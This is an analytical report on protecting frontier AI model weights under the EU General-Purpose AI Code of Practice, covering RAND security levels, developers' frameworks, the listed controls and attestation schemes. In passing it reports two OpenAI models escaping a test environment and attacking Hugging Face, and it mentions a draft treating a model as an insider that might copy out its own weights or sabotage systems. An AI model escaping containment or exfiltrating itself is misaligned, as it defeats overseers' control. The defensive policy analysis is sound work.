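# Proportionate security for frontier AI models: staged protection and equivalent alternatives to listed controls

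## Why model weights are guarded and what the EU code allows

Frontier AI security means protecting the most capable AI models, and the computers that hold them, against theft, unauthorised access and sabotage. Companies that develop the most advanced general-purpose models have a commercial interest in this security, and the EU's AI Act also makes it a legal duty. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to fulfil that duty. Its Safety and Security chapter (hereafter "the Code") lists specific controls, but developers may phase them in as their models grow more capable, and may replace a listed control with another that achieves the same result. How much flexibility is safe depends on what a thief would gain and who the thief might be.

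### What a thief gains

The main target is a model's weights (the Code calls them parameters), the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* says they represent the model's knowledge. They are expensive to produce. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024), a report from the American research organisation RAND, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-backed expert review, puts the cost of developing a closed model at hundreds of millions of dollars.

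A thief who steals the weights avoids that expense. According to RAND, the thief then needs only computing power and the model's architecture to use the model. RAND estimated in 2024 that the computing power would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The architecture is the structure the weights fit into, and a thief might be able to infer it from the weights themselves.

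Weights are also easier to protect than a developer's other secrets. They fill terabytes, so a copy in transit is large enough to notice, and few people need to read them in full. An engineer can remember an architecture, by contrast. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, which extended its earlier work to research ideas, found that these are scattered across source code, documents and conversations, and that a brief chat can reveal some of them.

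Someone who steals a model's weights gets its abilities without most of the restraints on their use. When a customer uses a closed model, the request goes to the developer's computers, where the developer can filter it, log it and close the account. CBS News reports that Anthropic did this with accounts that had used its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development. A thief who runs the model on other hardware bypasses these controls. The stolen copy is still trained to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who holds the weights can alter them to remove that behavior. Justin Cappos, a professor of cybersecurity at New York University, told CBS News that safeguards on openly published weights are "effectively meaningless". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likens stolen weights to published ones, except that the new holder may apply no mitigations at all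 and does not face the legal, commercial or reputational pressures on a legitimate developer.

A developer cannot undo the theft of model weights. Copying leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice the theft and has nothing to take back. A company can fix a flaw in its hosted service for every user at once, but it cannot fix a stolen copy on someone else's machines. If the thief publishes the weights, guarding the remaining copies becomes pointless.

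The damage from a theft shrinks over time, because a stolen model matters most while it is ahead of what anyone can legally download. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that the theft of leading weights could erase years of a country's technological advantage and intensify the race between rivals. A thief gains much less from a model that freely available ones have overtaken, which is one reason to tie protection to capability rather than require the same protection for every model.

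### RAND's scale of attackers and protections

"Secure" means little until someone says against whom. RAND supplied the vocabulary that much of the field now uses. Its authors interviewed 32 experts, among them government security specialists and senior staff of frontier AI companies, and sorted attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. For each class they defined a security level, SL1 to SL5, as the protection needed to withstand it:

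- SL1 can likely stop amateurs (OC1), such as a hobbyist who fires off untargeted attacks and hopes that one lands.
- SL2 can likely stop most professional but opportunistic attacks of moderate effort (OC2), such as those of a skilled hacker working alone.
- SL3 can likely stop cybercrime syndicates and insiders (OC3), such as a disgruntled employee.
- SL4 can likely stop most standard operations by the leading cyber powers (OC4), such as an intelligence agency's routine espionage.
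- SL5 could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5), such as one of the handful of targets on which such a state concentrates its best teams.

The classes describe operations rather than organisations. The same state might mount more than a hundred OC4 operations a year and only a few at OC5, and a formidable criminal group's opportunistic attempt counts as OC2. RAND also used weaker wording for the highest security level, writing "likely" for the first four levels but only "could plausibly be claimed" for SL5. It judged SL5 impossible to achieve as of mid-2024, at least without further research and probably the help of national security agencies.

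The levels are based on a catalogue of 38 attack vectors, or routes to the weights, in nine categories. These range from guessed passwords and outdated software to bribery, eavesdropping on a machine's electromagnetic emissions, and armed break-ins. Cost is not a reliable barrier, since RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. For each vector, the experts scored from 1 to 5 how likely a single operation of each class would be to succeed against an average technology company with SL1 protection. As a starting rule, RAND then placed each countermeasure at the lowest level whose attackers could feasibly use the vector it counters. Eight vectors are probably out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but open to OC4 or OC5, so a company could reasonably leave those eight unaddressed if it worries only about criminals, but not if it worries about states.

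Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. SL3 requires two independent layers of security, SL4 four, and SL5 eight. Extra effort in one category does not make up for a gap in another. A developer can encrypt its main store of weights well and still have them stolen from a forgotten second copy on a weaker server. Anyone who proposes to swap one control for another has to consider this, since even an excellent new control may block a different route of attack from the old one.

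The scale rests on expert judgement rather than trials of finished systems. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but much less on the upper levels, where some thought the SL3 measures were enough to stop every attacker and others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND declined to call its benchmarks a complete standard or a compliance regime. The levels are best read as shared terms for stating a security goal. Their content is fairly firm up to SL3 and increasingly contested above it.

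### The public record of thefts

Few leaks or thefts of model weights are publicly known. RAND counted one irreversible leak of a model among the most capable of its time, "and arguably two", citing press reports on a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025, though it noted other breaches at leading companies, including an intrusion into Microsoft's email systems. The two findings are compatible if leaks are counted separately from thefts.

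The question was still open at the end of September 2026, when Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' select committee on China, wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to reach their weights, and an account of their defences. Alper covered the letters for Reuters in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* and wrote that few cases of stolen weights are known, which is a weaker claim than saying there are none.

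Her article separates such theft from distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the answers of a better one. OpenAI and Anthropic have reported many instances of Chinese companies doing this. RAND includes distillation among its 38 vectors because it studied mimicry as well as copying, but theft and distillation call for different defences. Distillation uses answers that the developer's service normally provides, so protecting the weights better does not stop it.

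Other evidence suggests interest in the companies' secrets but does not involve weight theft. According to Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*, prosecutors charged an OpenAI employee with trying to record audio through a device hidden behind a conference room television. His lawyer pointed out that the charge concerns a federal recording statute, not trade secrets or work for a foreign government.

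A short list of confirmed thefts is weak evidence that the weights are safe. RAND notes that most intrusions by advanced attackers go undiscovered for years, and many of the national security experts it consulted said that the great majority of top-tier state operations they knew of had never become public. Companies also have little reason to disclose thefts. The list could be short because defences are good, because attackers have not yet tried hard, or because successful thefts have gone unnoticed or unannounced. Security rules therefore have to be based on what an attacker could do rather than on known thefts.

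### The duty and its two permissions

Article 55 of the AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model "with systemic risk" to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of total computation. The article does not define "adequate" or specify which attackers a developer must withstand or which controls it must install.

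The Code fills that gap for developers that sign it. Independent experts drafted it, and the text appears in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Signatories report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. In Commitment 6, they undertake to protect their models over the whole life cycle, so that the risks from unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft stay acceptable. The commitment lapses once the developer has published the weights or securely deleted them, and it exempts any model less capable than one that the public can already download. The exemption follows the reasoning about theft set out above, since a thief would gain nothing new from such a model.

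Under Measure 6.1, each signatory defines a security goal that states which attackers its protections are meant to stop. By default, Measure 6.2 has signatories implement protections that meet this goal, including the measures listed in Appendix 4. A signatory may depart from a listed measure if it adopts "alternative security mitigations that achieve the respective mitigation objectives", and implementation "may be staged appropriately in line with the increase in model capabilities".

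A signatory that uses an alternative measure must still achieve the listed control's objective, and one that stages a control must still implement it later. The Code mentions a company's "organisational context and digital infrastructure" only as an example of a ground for substitution, so a signatory may presumably choose a substitute because it costs less, provided that it achieves the objective. The wording on delays is looser, since they must "appropriately" match the growth in a model's capabilities and Measure 6.2 does not define that word. A signatory must justify each alternative measure in its Model Report, the document that explains a model's risks and protections to the AI Office. The report's required contents include no separate entry for a decision to delay a control, although the signatory must still show how its existing protections meet the security goal.

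### Why a drafter would leave room

A year before the Code appeared, RAND described the choice between flexible cybersecurity frameworks and prescriptive technical standards. General frameworks increasingly let each organisation set its own requirements. This suits a firm that bears its own losses, but companies can reach very different conclusions about how much security is enough, and a company can follow such a framework faithfully and remain insecure. Narrow technical standards prescribe more, but they can divert a security team from fixing actual weaknesses to completing checklists. The Code takes a middle course by listing controls, stating the objective behind each, and allowing alternatives that meet the same objective.

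Companies' systems differ, and a control that works in one setting may be useless in another. RAND distinguished five settings in which a developer must protect a model, from the cluster that trains it to a customer's own premises. The chairs who led the drafting expected only about 5 to 15 companies to fall under these obligations, few enough that rules could conceivably be tailored to each. But they also cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the computing threshold within a few years, and a rigid list would suit that larger group badly.

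Security techniques also become outdated. In mid-2024 RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing, which processes data inside a hardware-isolated environment that the machine's operator cannot read, was the strategic next step but was not yet ready for production. Two years later *AI Security Priorities* discussed dedicated hardware for weights in settings where such isolation would not be enough. A law that mandated the best practice of either year would soon have required companies to use inferior methods. The European Commission's text addresses this in a recital, one of the introductory clauses that guide how to read the commitments. If developers can demonstrate "equal or superior safety or security outcomes" by more efficient means, their method counts as an advance in the state of the art and merits consideration for wider use.

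Strong security is also expensive and slows development. RAND found that SL4 requires significantly greater sacrifices of productivity and convenience than the levels below it, and that some SL5 measures would take years and require redesigning data centres. In July 2026, after two of its models escaped a test environment and attacked the software library Hugging Face, OpenAI tightened its infrastructure controls "at the cost of research velocity", Conger reported in *Autonomous Threat*. If every model needed the strongest protection from its first day, developers would face this expense and delay even for models that hardly anyone would try to steal.

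These are good reasons for flexibility, but developers can also use each of them as an excuse. A developer saves money by proposing a cheaper control or a later date, while much of the harm from a theft would fall on other people. It also knows its own systems far better than any regulator does. The two permissions are therefore justified only to the extent that someone can test the claims developers make under them.

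### What proportionality means in the Code

Proportionality is supposed to limit this flexibility. Under the third recital of the Code, the assessment and mitigation of systemic risks "should be proportionate to the risks", particularly in the detail of documentation and reporting at each point in a model's life. A different recital calls for simplified ways of compliance for small and medium-sized firms, such as exemption from some reporting commitments. Commitment 7 accordingly lets these firms submit a less detailed Model Report. Nothing in Commitment 6 lowers the level of protection for small companies, which makes sense because a dangerous model is just as dangerous when stolen from a small company as from a large one.

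Proportionality can therefore raise security requirements as well as lower them. The recitals add that appropriate measures will often be at least state of the art, unless a developer can conclusively rule out systemic risk with less advanced ones, and they invoke the precautionary principle where the scientific evidence is incomplete. On that reading, a developer unsure how capable its next model will be has a reason to strengthen its protections early and could not easily use that uncertainty to justify waiting.

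The provisions build on one another, so a mistake in one carries into those that follow. A developer names the attackers it means to stop (the goal), selects protections against them (the controls), decides when each must be in force (timing), argues for any replacement (substitution) and submits the whole to outside scrutiny (checking). A substitute that equals a listed measure against amateurs may be worthless against an intelligence agency, so nobody can judge whether the two are equivalent until the developer has said which of these attackers it means to stop.

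## Choosing which attackers to defend against

Measure 6.1 of the Code requires each signatory to define a security goal that covers non-state outsiders, insiders, and any "other expected threat actors". The goal must also reflect the current and expected capabilities of the signatory's models. The measure sets no minimum capability for these attackers, though two earlier drafts set one at RAND's SL3, the level that can likely stop cybercrime syndicates and insiders.

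### How a signatory arrives at a goal

Choosing which attackers to defend against starts with assessing the model. In the European Commission's final text, Measure 4.1 requires signatories to divide each major risk into tiers, defined mainly by what a model can do. One tier might begin where a model gives a novice real help in making a biological weapon. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above any the current model has reached.

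Measure 1.1 then requires the signatory's safety framework to outline the protections each tier would call for. The framework must also estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, but the company has to state its assumptions. This estimate helps clarify what "expected capabilities" means in Measure 6.1. A company that forecasts a dangerous capability for next spring cannot easily defend a security goal based only on this autumn's model. *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template for developers by the research organisation METR, also puts forecasts of higher tiers before security.

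The signatory next names its attackers, but the wording allows very different readings. "Non-state external threats" could mean the hobbyist at the bottom of RAND's scale or a crime syndicate in the middle of it. An insider could be a careless contractor or an engineer with administrator rights who secretly works for a foreign intelligence service. Even naming "states" would be imprecise, since one state runs operations of very different strength. An outsider could test the goal only if it specified the class of operation and the access an insider starts with, and Measure 6.1 does not require either.

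The word "expected" matters most for state attackers. On a plain reading, a developer that expects a foreign intelligence service to try to steal its weights has to include that service in its security goal. But the Code does not define how likely an attack must be to count as expected, and the developer makes the first judgement. Ro Khanna's letters of September 2026 make it harder for the five companies that received them to claim they had not considered that states might be interested in their weights.

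Commitment 6 limits this choice by requiring protection good enough to keep the risk from theft acceptable. Measure 4.1 adds a safety margin that must allow for later gains in capability, tests that underestimate the model, and protections that someone gets around. If the risk is not acceptable, Measure 4.2 bars the company from proceeding with the model until it is. A developer that plans to stop only amateurs would therefore need to explain in its Model Report why the risk of theft by more capable attackers is acceptable. The report must also set out how far the protections align with guidance such as RAND's, but the developer does not have to reach any particular level.

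### How the minimum disappeared

The SL3 minimum first appeared in the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Signatories would have committed to protections designed to defeat "highly motivated and well-resourced non-state actors", including insiders, in line with RAND's SL3 benchmark. The draft only encouraged signatories that expected state attackers to work towards SL4 or above. The drafters explained that they had named the level they thought appropriate because respondents had asked for more concrete security measures, and that they expected feedback on it.

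Two industry submissions in the German parliament's lobbying register criticised how closely the draft prescribed particular controls, but neither objected to SL3 as such. In *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, a group of model providers described some of the controls as untested and asked the drafters to replace the measures on stored weights and on access to them with "outcome-based security goals". *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* made a similar request and also asked for security to vary with the risk profile of each asset.

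The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) largely met the request. It turned the specific controls into "illustrative examples" and required signatories to meet "at least the RAND SL3 security goal or equivalent", a firmer minimum than the second draft's. It also turned the encouragement about SL4 into a conditional duty. A signatory that could reasonably foresee OC4 operations, the routine work of leading cyber powers, would have had to research and implement protections in line with at least SL4. The draft also widened the idea of an insider to include the AI model itself, which might copy its own weights out or sabotage the developer's systems.

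Critics objected to the draft for different reasons. The technology sector still had "serious concerns", Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews in *Industry flags 'serious concerns' with latest draft of EU AI code*. In *Feedback on version 3, GPAI Code of Practice*, the AI ethics researcher Joanna Bryson (2025) asked why the security commitment covered only non-state attackers, which she thought too narrow. The conditional SL4 duty addressed her objection only for developers who foresaw state attackers.

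The final text of July 2025 contains neither the SL3 minimum nor the SL4 duty. Inside Global Tech's *AI Office Publishes Final Version of the Code of Practice* (2025) listed the SL4 commitment among several that the drafters dropped while shortening and simplifying the chapter. In the third draft, a note after each commitment explained what had changed. The chairs' statement accompanying the final version mentions "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints" in general terms, but gives no reason for removing the security minimum.

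The surrounding evidence suggests industry pressure but doesn't prove it. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk about the drafting, mentions more than ten workshops with model providers. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* says that members of the European Parliament complained they had not been consulted on significant late changes, while most providers had reportedly received the full final draft. But the same article quotes an industry association that found the result overly prescriptive, so the companies did not get everything they wanted.

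There are also reasonable arguments for dropping a fixed level. RAND did not propose its scale as a compliance regime. SL3 might be excessive for many of the hundreds of models that could soon pass the computing threshold, and too low for the most dangerous ones. A company could also treat the minimum as all it had to do.

The third draft required developers to meet a fixed security goal but let them choose how. The final Code lets developers choose the goal, and Appendix 4 lists the measures they must implement, while permitting equivalents. These requirements apply even to a signatory that chooses a modest goal, but the Code no longer sets a minimum strength of attacker that the measures must together withstand.

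### From capability to protection in the companies' frameworks

Developers had begun to link capability to security before the Code existed. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published policies of this kind by December 2025. The earliest dated from September 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one. METR found that every policy in its original 2024 study used capability thresholds, which are defined levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger protection.

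*Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, compares Measure 6.1 with the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The table below covers four of the five frameworks, in the 2025 versions the institute used. Anthropic has since replaced its policy, so its rows show the company's reasoning in 2025 rather than its current commitments.

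| Developer and version | Capability threshold | Attacker to be stopped | Protection required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 (September 2025) | First threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Professional but opportunistic attackers | RAND level 2 |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 | AI substantially accelerates AI research | Crime syndicates and insiders | RAND level 3 |
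| Google DeepMind, 3.0 | AI fully automates AI research | Standard operations by leading cyber powers | RAND level 4 |
| Anthropic, 2.2 (May 2025, since replaced) | Significant help with such weapons for people with basic technical training | Criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and most insiders | ASL-3 Security Standard |
| Anthropic, 2.2 | AI fully automates the work of an entry-level remote researcher | The same | ASL-3 Security Standard |
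| OpenAI, 2 (April 2025) | "High" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | None named for the threshold | Security controls of a "High" standard |
| OpenAI, 2 | "Critical" capability in the same fields | None named for the threshold | Stricter safeguards, during development as well as at release |
| xAI (August 2025) | None; one standard for all critical model information | A motivated non-state actor | Security sufficient to prevent theft by that actor |

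For Google DeepMind, the attackers in the table follow from RAND's definitions of the levels. The other three companies don't express their requirements on RAND's scale, so the requirements are hard to compare directly. "ASL" stands for AI Safety Level, Anthropic's own ranking. In its May 2025 report on ASL-3, Anthropic separated the Deployment Standard, which covers misuse of the model through the company's service, from the Security Standard, which covers theft.

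OpenAI's framework is the hardest to match with Measure 6.1, because it bases the grade of control on a capability without identifying which attackers the controls are meant to stop. xAI's document names an attacker in a single phrase but does not vary the attacker as the models improve, although the Code requires the security goal to take account of expected capabilities.

Google DeepMind and Anthropic both match protection to a model's capabilities, but they disagree about how much a model needs once it can help someone make weapons. Their thresholds for that capability are broadly similar. Google DeepMind recommends level 2, which can likely stop a skilled hacker working alone, while Anthropic wanted protection from organised criminals as well. Level 2 would have been too low under the third draft, which required SL3 for every model with systemic risk, even before it could help anyone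 make a weapon. Under the final text, Google DeepMind can justify level 2 if it can also justify the remaining risk as acceptable.

### Why Google DeepMind recommends level 2 for one danger and level 4 for another

Google DeepMind has published more of its reasoning than most developers. It weighs the harm a leak could do, including whether society could adapt afterwards, against the slower innovation and narrower access that stronger security causes. It presents the resulting security levels as recommendations for the whole field.

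A model at the first weapons threshold helps people with few skills of their own the most, and such people rarely have the means to break into a well-defended company. Level 2 would stop most of them from stealing the weights directly. If the weights leaked anyway, a person with the model would still need materials, equipment and some practical ability, and governments can watch for suspicious purchases or prepare medical countermeasures. A leak could still cause harm despite these remaining defences.

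Whoever holds a model that can automate AI research can use it to build better models, whose capabilities the original developer cannot list in advance. Google DeepMind is concerned that a leak at this stage could leave governments and companies less time to learn to manage each new capability. A state with large data centres is a more likely thief than a lone hacker, because it could put an automated researcher to work at once, while the hacker could not afford the computing power to run it at scale. Both the size of the harm and the strength of the likely thief point to level 4.

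The weak point is the assumption that the thief and the eventual user are the same person. A competent group could steal a model with weapons knowledge, then sell it or post it online for free. An unskilled user would then get the weights without defeating any security. Level 2 looks sufficient if most thieves would keep what they steal, but quite inadequate if even a few would publish it. This objection weakens the case for stopping at level 2, but not Google DeepMind's distinction between the two dangers, since automated research would still deserve more protection than weapons assistance.

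### Putting the choice as a calculation

The reasoning behind these frameworks can be written as a simple product:

expected added harm = chance of theft × (harm possible with the stolen model − harm possible without it)

A developer would work this out for each kind of attacker and add up the results. The last term covers what the thief could do with openly available models, ordinary software and its own expertise. Stronger security reduces the chance of theft and is worth buying as long as the harm it prevents exceeds its cost.

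Whether an upgrade is worth buying depends heavily on how much harm a theft would add. Suppose, with invented figures, that an upgrade costs $200 million and lowers the chance of theft over a model's useful life from 10 percent to 4 percent. If a theft would add $1 billion of harm, the upgrade prevents $60 million of expected harm and is not worth its price. If a theft would add $20 billion, the upgrade prevents $1.2 billion and is clearly worthwhile. But if a free model already makes nine tenths of that $20 billion possible, the stolen model adds only $2 billion, so the upgrade prevents $120 million and is again not worth its price.

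The Code's exemption for models weaker than an openly downloadable one is based on this last step. The exemption needs care because a model may be weaker than open models overall but better at one dangerous skill, so the subtraction has to use the skill that matters for the harm in question. The right level of protection can also drop suddenly when a rival publishes comparable weights.

No developer can estimate these terms with much confidence, because the thin public record of thefts gives almost no basis for the probabilities and estimates of catastrophic harm can differ by orders of magnitude. The drafting principles in the third draft from the European Commission described a proportionate measure as one that is suitable, necessary and not excessively burdensome, and called for more stringent measures where a risk of severe harm is uncertain. Under that approach, a developer who cannot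 choose between two levels should take the higher one.

The result also depends on whose costs the calculation includes. In the example, a company pays the whole $200 million but would bear only part of the $20 billion. If it counts only its own losses, it will choose too low a security level. Commitment 6 corrects for this in principle by requiring that systemic risks be acceptable, since those are risks to the public.

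### Leaving out states and sophisticated insiders

Several developers have said that their protections do not aim to stop every attacker. The ASL-3 standard in Anthropic's 2025 policy excluded state programmes that specifically targeted the company, for example with new attack methods or by compromising an employee. It also excluded a small number of non-state groups with comparable resources, and sophisticated insiders, meaning staff who had or could request access to the systems that process weights. It did aim to stop state hackers who used broad, untargeted methods. xAI's standard aims to stop a motivated non-state actor and leaves out states altogether. Google DeepMind's level 2 implicitly leaves them out too, because RAND would expect a serious state operation to defeat it.

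Anthropic's stated reason for excluding states follows the calculation above. It expected further testing to confirm that a model at this threshold would not meaningfully increase states' ability to do harm. A major power that wants chemical or biological weapons already has scientists and laboratories, so the term in brackets is small. This argument is sound for weapons but applies poorly to cyber operations or AI research, where a state could exploit a stolen model better than anyone else. It also fails if the state guards its copy poorly and someone else steals it.

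The argument does not work for insiders. A disgruntled engineer has no weapons programme, and could gain as much from the model as any other individual, or pass it on. The more plausible reason for not defending against insiders is that researchers need access to powerful models to do their work, and controls strict enough to stop a skilled colleague would slow everyone down. A developer may reasonably decide that this slowdown is too great for now, but it should then give that as its reason rather than claim that the risk is small.

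This exclusion also fits awkwardly with the Code. Measure 6.1 lets a developer leave out states it does not expect to be attacked by, but it names insider threats without that condition. A signatory could argue that it covers insiders in general while leaving out the most sophisticated, and the text does not forbid this. However, the insiders with the best access to the weights most need covering, and a goal that omits them protects mainly against employees who would struggle to steal the model.

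Feasibility is a better reason for leaving the strongest states out of the security goal. RAND judged SL5 out of reach in 2024, and a developer gains nothing by naming an attacker it cannot stop. But if theft by a top-tier state operation would be catastrophic and no available protection can prevent it, the developer still has to show under Commitment 4 that the remaining risk is acceptable, or hold the model back.

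### Thieves choose by value

A developer's risk tiers are based on a model's danger to the public, but a thief may want the model for other reasons, such as avoiding the cost of training one. A new model that is the world's best at programming but useless for weapons could be in the lowest risk tier and still be a prime target for industrial espionage. If the developer sets security by tier alone, the model that thieves most want could get the weakest protection.

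This objection is right that a model is more likely to be stolen the more valuable it is to the thief, but it is weaker on how much harm the theft would cause. If the stolen model adds little to anyone's ability to cause large-scale harm, its loss is mainly a commercial matter. The Code concerns systemic risks and does not need to protect a company's profits, which the company already has a strong incentive to protect without a regulator's help.

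A thief who takes a model below the threshold can train it further, and may push it over the threshold without any of the original developer's safeguards. An intruder who breaks in to steal a valuable model may also stay in the network until a dangerous one arrives. So a developer should first set its security goal by the strongest attacker that the model's value is likely to attract, and then ask how much harm each likely attacker could do. Measure 6.1's reference to "expected threat actors" supports this order, since commercial value is one of the best grounds for expecting an attack.

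### Rivals may be easier to rob

Google DeepMind describes a further difficulty as a collective action problem. If several companies hold models of similar ability, an expensive upgrade at the best-defended one does little for the public, because a thief can get much the same capability from another. Google DeepMind has said that its adoption of the recommended levels may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

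Suppose four developers have equivalent models and each faces an independent 20 percent chance of theft. The chance that at least one model leaks is about 59 percent. If one developer cuts its own chance to 5 percent, the overall chance falls only to about 51 percent. If all four do so, it falls to about 19 percent. In practice, one developer's improvement probably reduces the overall chance even less, because thieves do not choose targets at random and may turn to whichever rival has the weakest defences.

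The argument no longer holds when one developer is clearly ahead, because no rival has an equivalent model to steal. Any reduction in the leader's risk of theft then reduces the overall risk by the same amount, so the leader has the weakest case for waiting for the others, at least while its lead lasts. Even when developers are equally advanced, a company that protects its weights delays the spread of the capability if its rivals' weights aren't stolen, and it shows those rivals that the protection is workable.

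The argument also suits any company that would rather not pay for better security, since each can point to the others and none has to improve. The usual remedy is an agreed minimum, which lets each company spend money on security knowing that its competitors must do the same. The SL3 requirement in the third draft would have set one for every signatory. Now that each developer sets its own goal, only the AI Office can provide something similar, by rejecting as inadequate any security goal well below those of comparable companies.

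## The listed security measures and the objective behind each

Each signatory chooses its own security goal, but all start from the same list of controls. Appendix 4 of the Code has 25 entries, each pairing a mitigation objective with a listed measure. One entry requires "accountability over all copies of stored model parameters", and its listed measure is a secure internal registry of where those copies are stored. Under the European Commission's text, a signatory may replace the measure but must still meet the objective.

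The listed measures cover five areas: general company security, the model weights, the interfaces through which people and programs access the weights, insider threats, and assurance that the other protections work. The table shows the main measures and the objective of each.

| Group | Mitigation objective | Listed measure |
|---|---|---|
| General security | Prevent unauthorised network access | Strong identity checks, including multi-factor authentication and zero-trust architecture |
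| General security | Reduce the risk from software flaws | Regular updates and patches |
| Weights | Account for every stored copy | Secure internal registry of devices and locations |
| Weights | Prevent copying to unmanaged devices | Access management, with alerts |
| Weights | Prevent access in transport and at rest | Encryption of at least 256-bit security, with keys on a Trusted Platform Module |
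| Weights | Prevent access during temporary storage | Decryption only for legitimate use, into non-persistent memory |
| Weights | Prevent access during use | Confidential computing with attestation, as appropriate |
| Weights | Prevent physical access | Entry for required staff only, and regular inspections |
| Interfaces | Prevent unnecessary access | Explicit authorisation, checked at least every six months |
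| Interfaces | Reduce the risk of exfiltration | Hardened interfaces, for example with output rate limits |
| Insiders | Protect weights from people who seek work in order to reach them | Background checks |
| Insiders | Reduce the risk of sabotage | Checks of training data for tampering |
| Assurance | Validate access controls and find gaps | Frequent red-teaming, as appropriate |
| Assurance | Detect malicious activity | Monitoring tools on all networks and devices |

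Zero-trust architecture checks every request, including those from inside the developer's own network. In red-teaming, testers attack the developer's systems, with its permission, to find weaknesses.

The protections must also meet the developer's security goal, so implementing all 25 measures may not be enough if, for example, that goal is to stop a foreign intelligence service. The two groups of measures on weights and interfaces cover "unreleased" parameters. These presumably include the parameters of a model already available through an online service, since Commitment 6 applies until the developer publishes the weights or deletes them.

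### Stored copies and their keys

When training ends, the weights are a set of very large files on the developer's storage servers. Engineers soon make more copies, perhaps a backup, one for testing and one for a data centre in another region, and a thief needs to steal only one copy.

The registry is meant to stop the developer losing track of a copy. After a break-in, investigators can also use it to see which copies the intruder could have reached, and without it a developer could hardly claim to have deleted a model everywhere. But a registry shows only the copies someone has recorded. The next measure partly fills this gap by requiring access management on every device that stores weights, with an alert if someone copies them to an unmanaged device, such as an engineer's personal laptop.

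Encryption protects a stolen copy, whether the thief removed a disk or tapped the link between two data centres. The listed strength of 256 bits allows about 10^77 possible keys, too many for anyone to try them all. A thief would look for the key instead, and storing it on the same disk as the files would make the encryption useless. The Code therefore names a Trusted Platform Module, a small security chip that keeps keys off the disk. The chip can also refuse to release a key unless the computer has started with the expected software.

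Once a server has legitimately unlocked its encrypted storage, any program with enough permission can read the decrypted files. An intruder who takes over an administrator's account therefore does not have to break the encryption.

### Loading the weights into memory

A server has to decrypt the weights to run the model, because its processors calculate with the unencrypted numbers. The main danger while loading is accidentally leaving an unencrypted copy on disk. A program might write the decrypted weights to a temporary file, or a crash might save the contents of memory, and the copy could stay there for months.

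The listed measure is to decrypt the weights only for legitimate use and only into non-persistent memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. Someone who later steals the server finds only the encrypted files. The measure does little against an intruder who already controls the running machine and can read its memory.

Encryption has long protected data on disk and across networks, but the protection disappears when a computer processes the data. This gap affects all computing, and Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference so even Cohere cannot see*, describes it for the prompts that companies send to a model. For the same reason, the model's weights sit unencrypted in memory for as long as the service runs.

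### Confidential computing and attestation

Confidential computing helps protect model weights while they are in use. The processor sets aside an isolated area, called a trusted execution environment, and keeps other software out of it, including the operating system and the administrator's tools. An intruder who takes over the rest of the server still cannot read the weights inside.

The isolation provides little protection if the developer sends the decryption key to the wrong place. A server could lack the trusted execution environment it is supposed to have, or it could run altered software inside a real one. Attestation checks for both problems before anyone releases the key. The hardware signs a statement about itself and the software it is running, and whoever holds the key checks that statement.

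The Weight Custody Manifest of September 2026 is a detailed public example. OPAQUE, which sells confidential computing, released it as a pre-1.0 open standard. It is for developers whose customers insist on running a model on infrastructure the customers control, such as a cloud in their own country. According to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, such a developer has a contract but no technical means of enforcing it.

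Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, explains the procedure in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. It works as follows:

1. The developer and a custodian, who runs the service that releases keys, both sign a manifest. The manifest identifies the weights, the software that may load them and the hardware evidence that the server must supply. It identifies software by its "measurement", a cryptographic fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software.
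2. The customer's server holds the encrypted weights and asks the custodian's service for the key. The service replies with a fresh challenge that works only once.
3. The server's hardware measures the running software. It then signs a statement that contains the measurement, the challenge and a temporary public key made for this exchange. If the manifest requires a particular kind of graphics processor, that processor must supply evidence too.
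4. The service checks that the signature traces back to a trusted hardware maker and that nobody has revoked the certificates behind it. It also checks that the challenge is the one it just issued and that the manifest lists the measurement.
5. If every check succeeds, the service encrypts the weights' key with the temporary public key, so that only the server that made the statement can open it. If any check fails, it sends nothing.

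The challenge stops an attacker from reusing an old statement made before the software changed. The temporary key protects against an attacker who forwards a genuine statement from someone else's approved server. The service would accept the statement, but the attacker could not decrypt the key it sent back. The custodian must also decide in advance which manifest to trust, because an attacker could otherwise write and correctly sign a manifest approving their own software.

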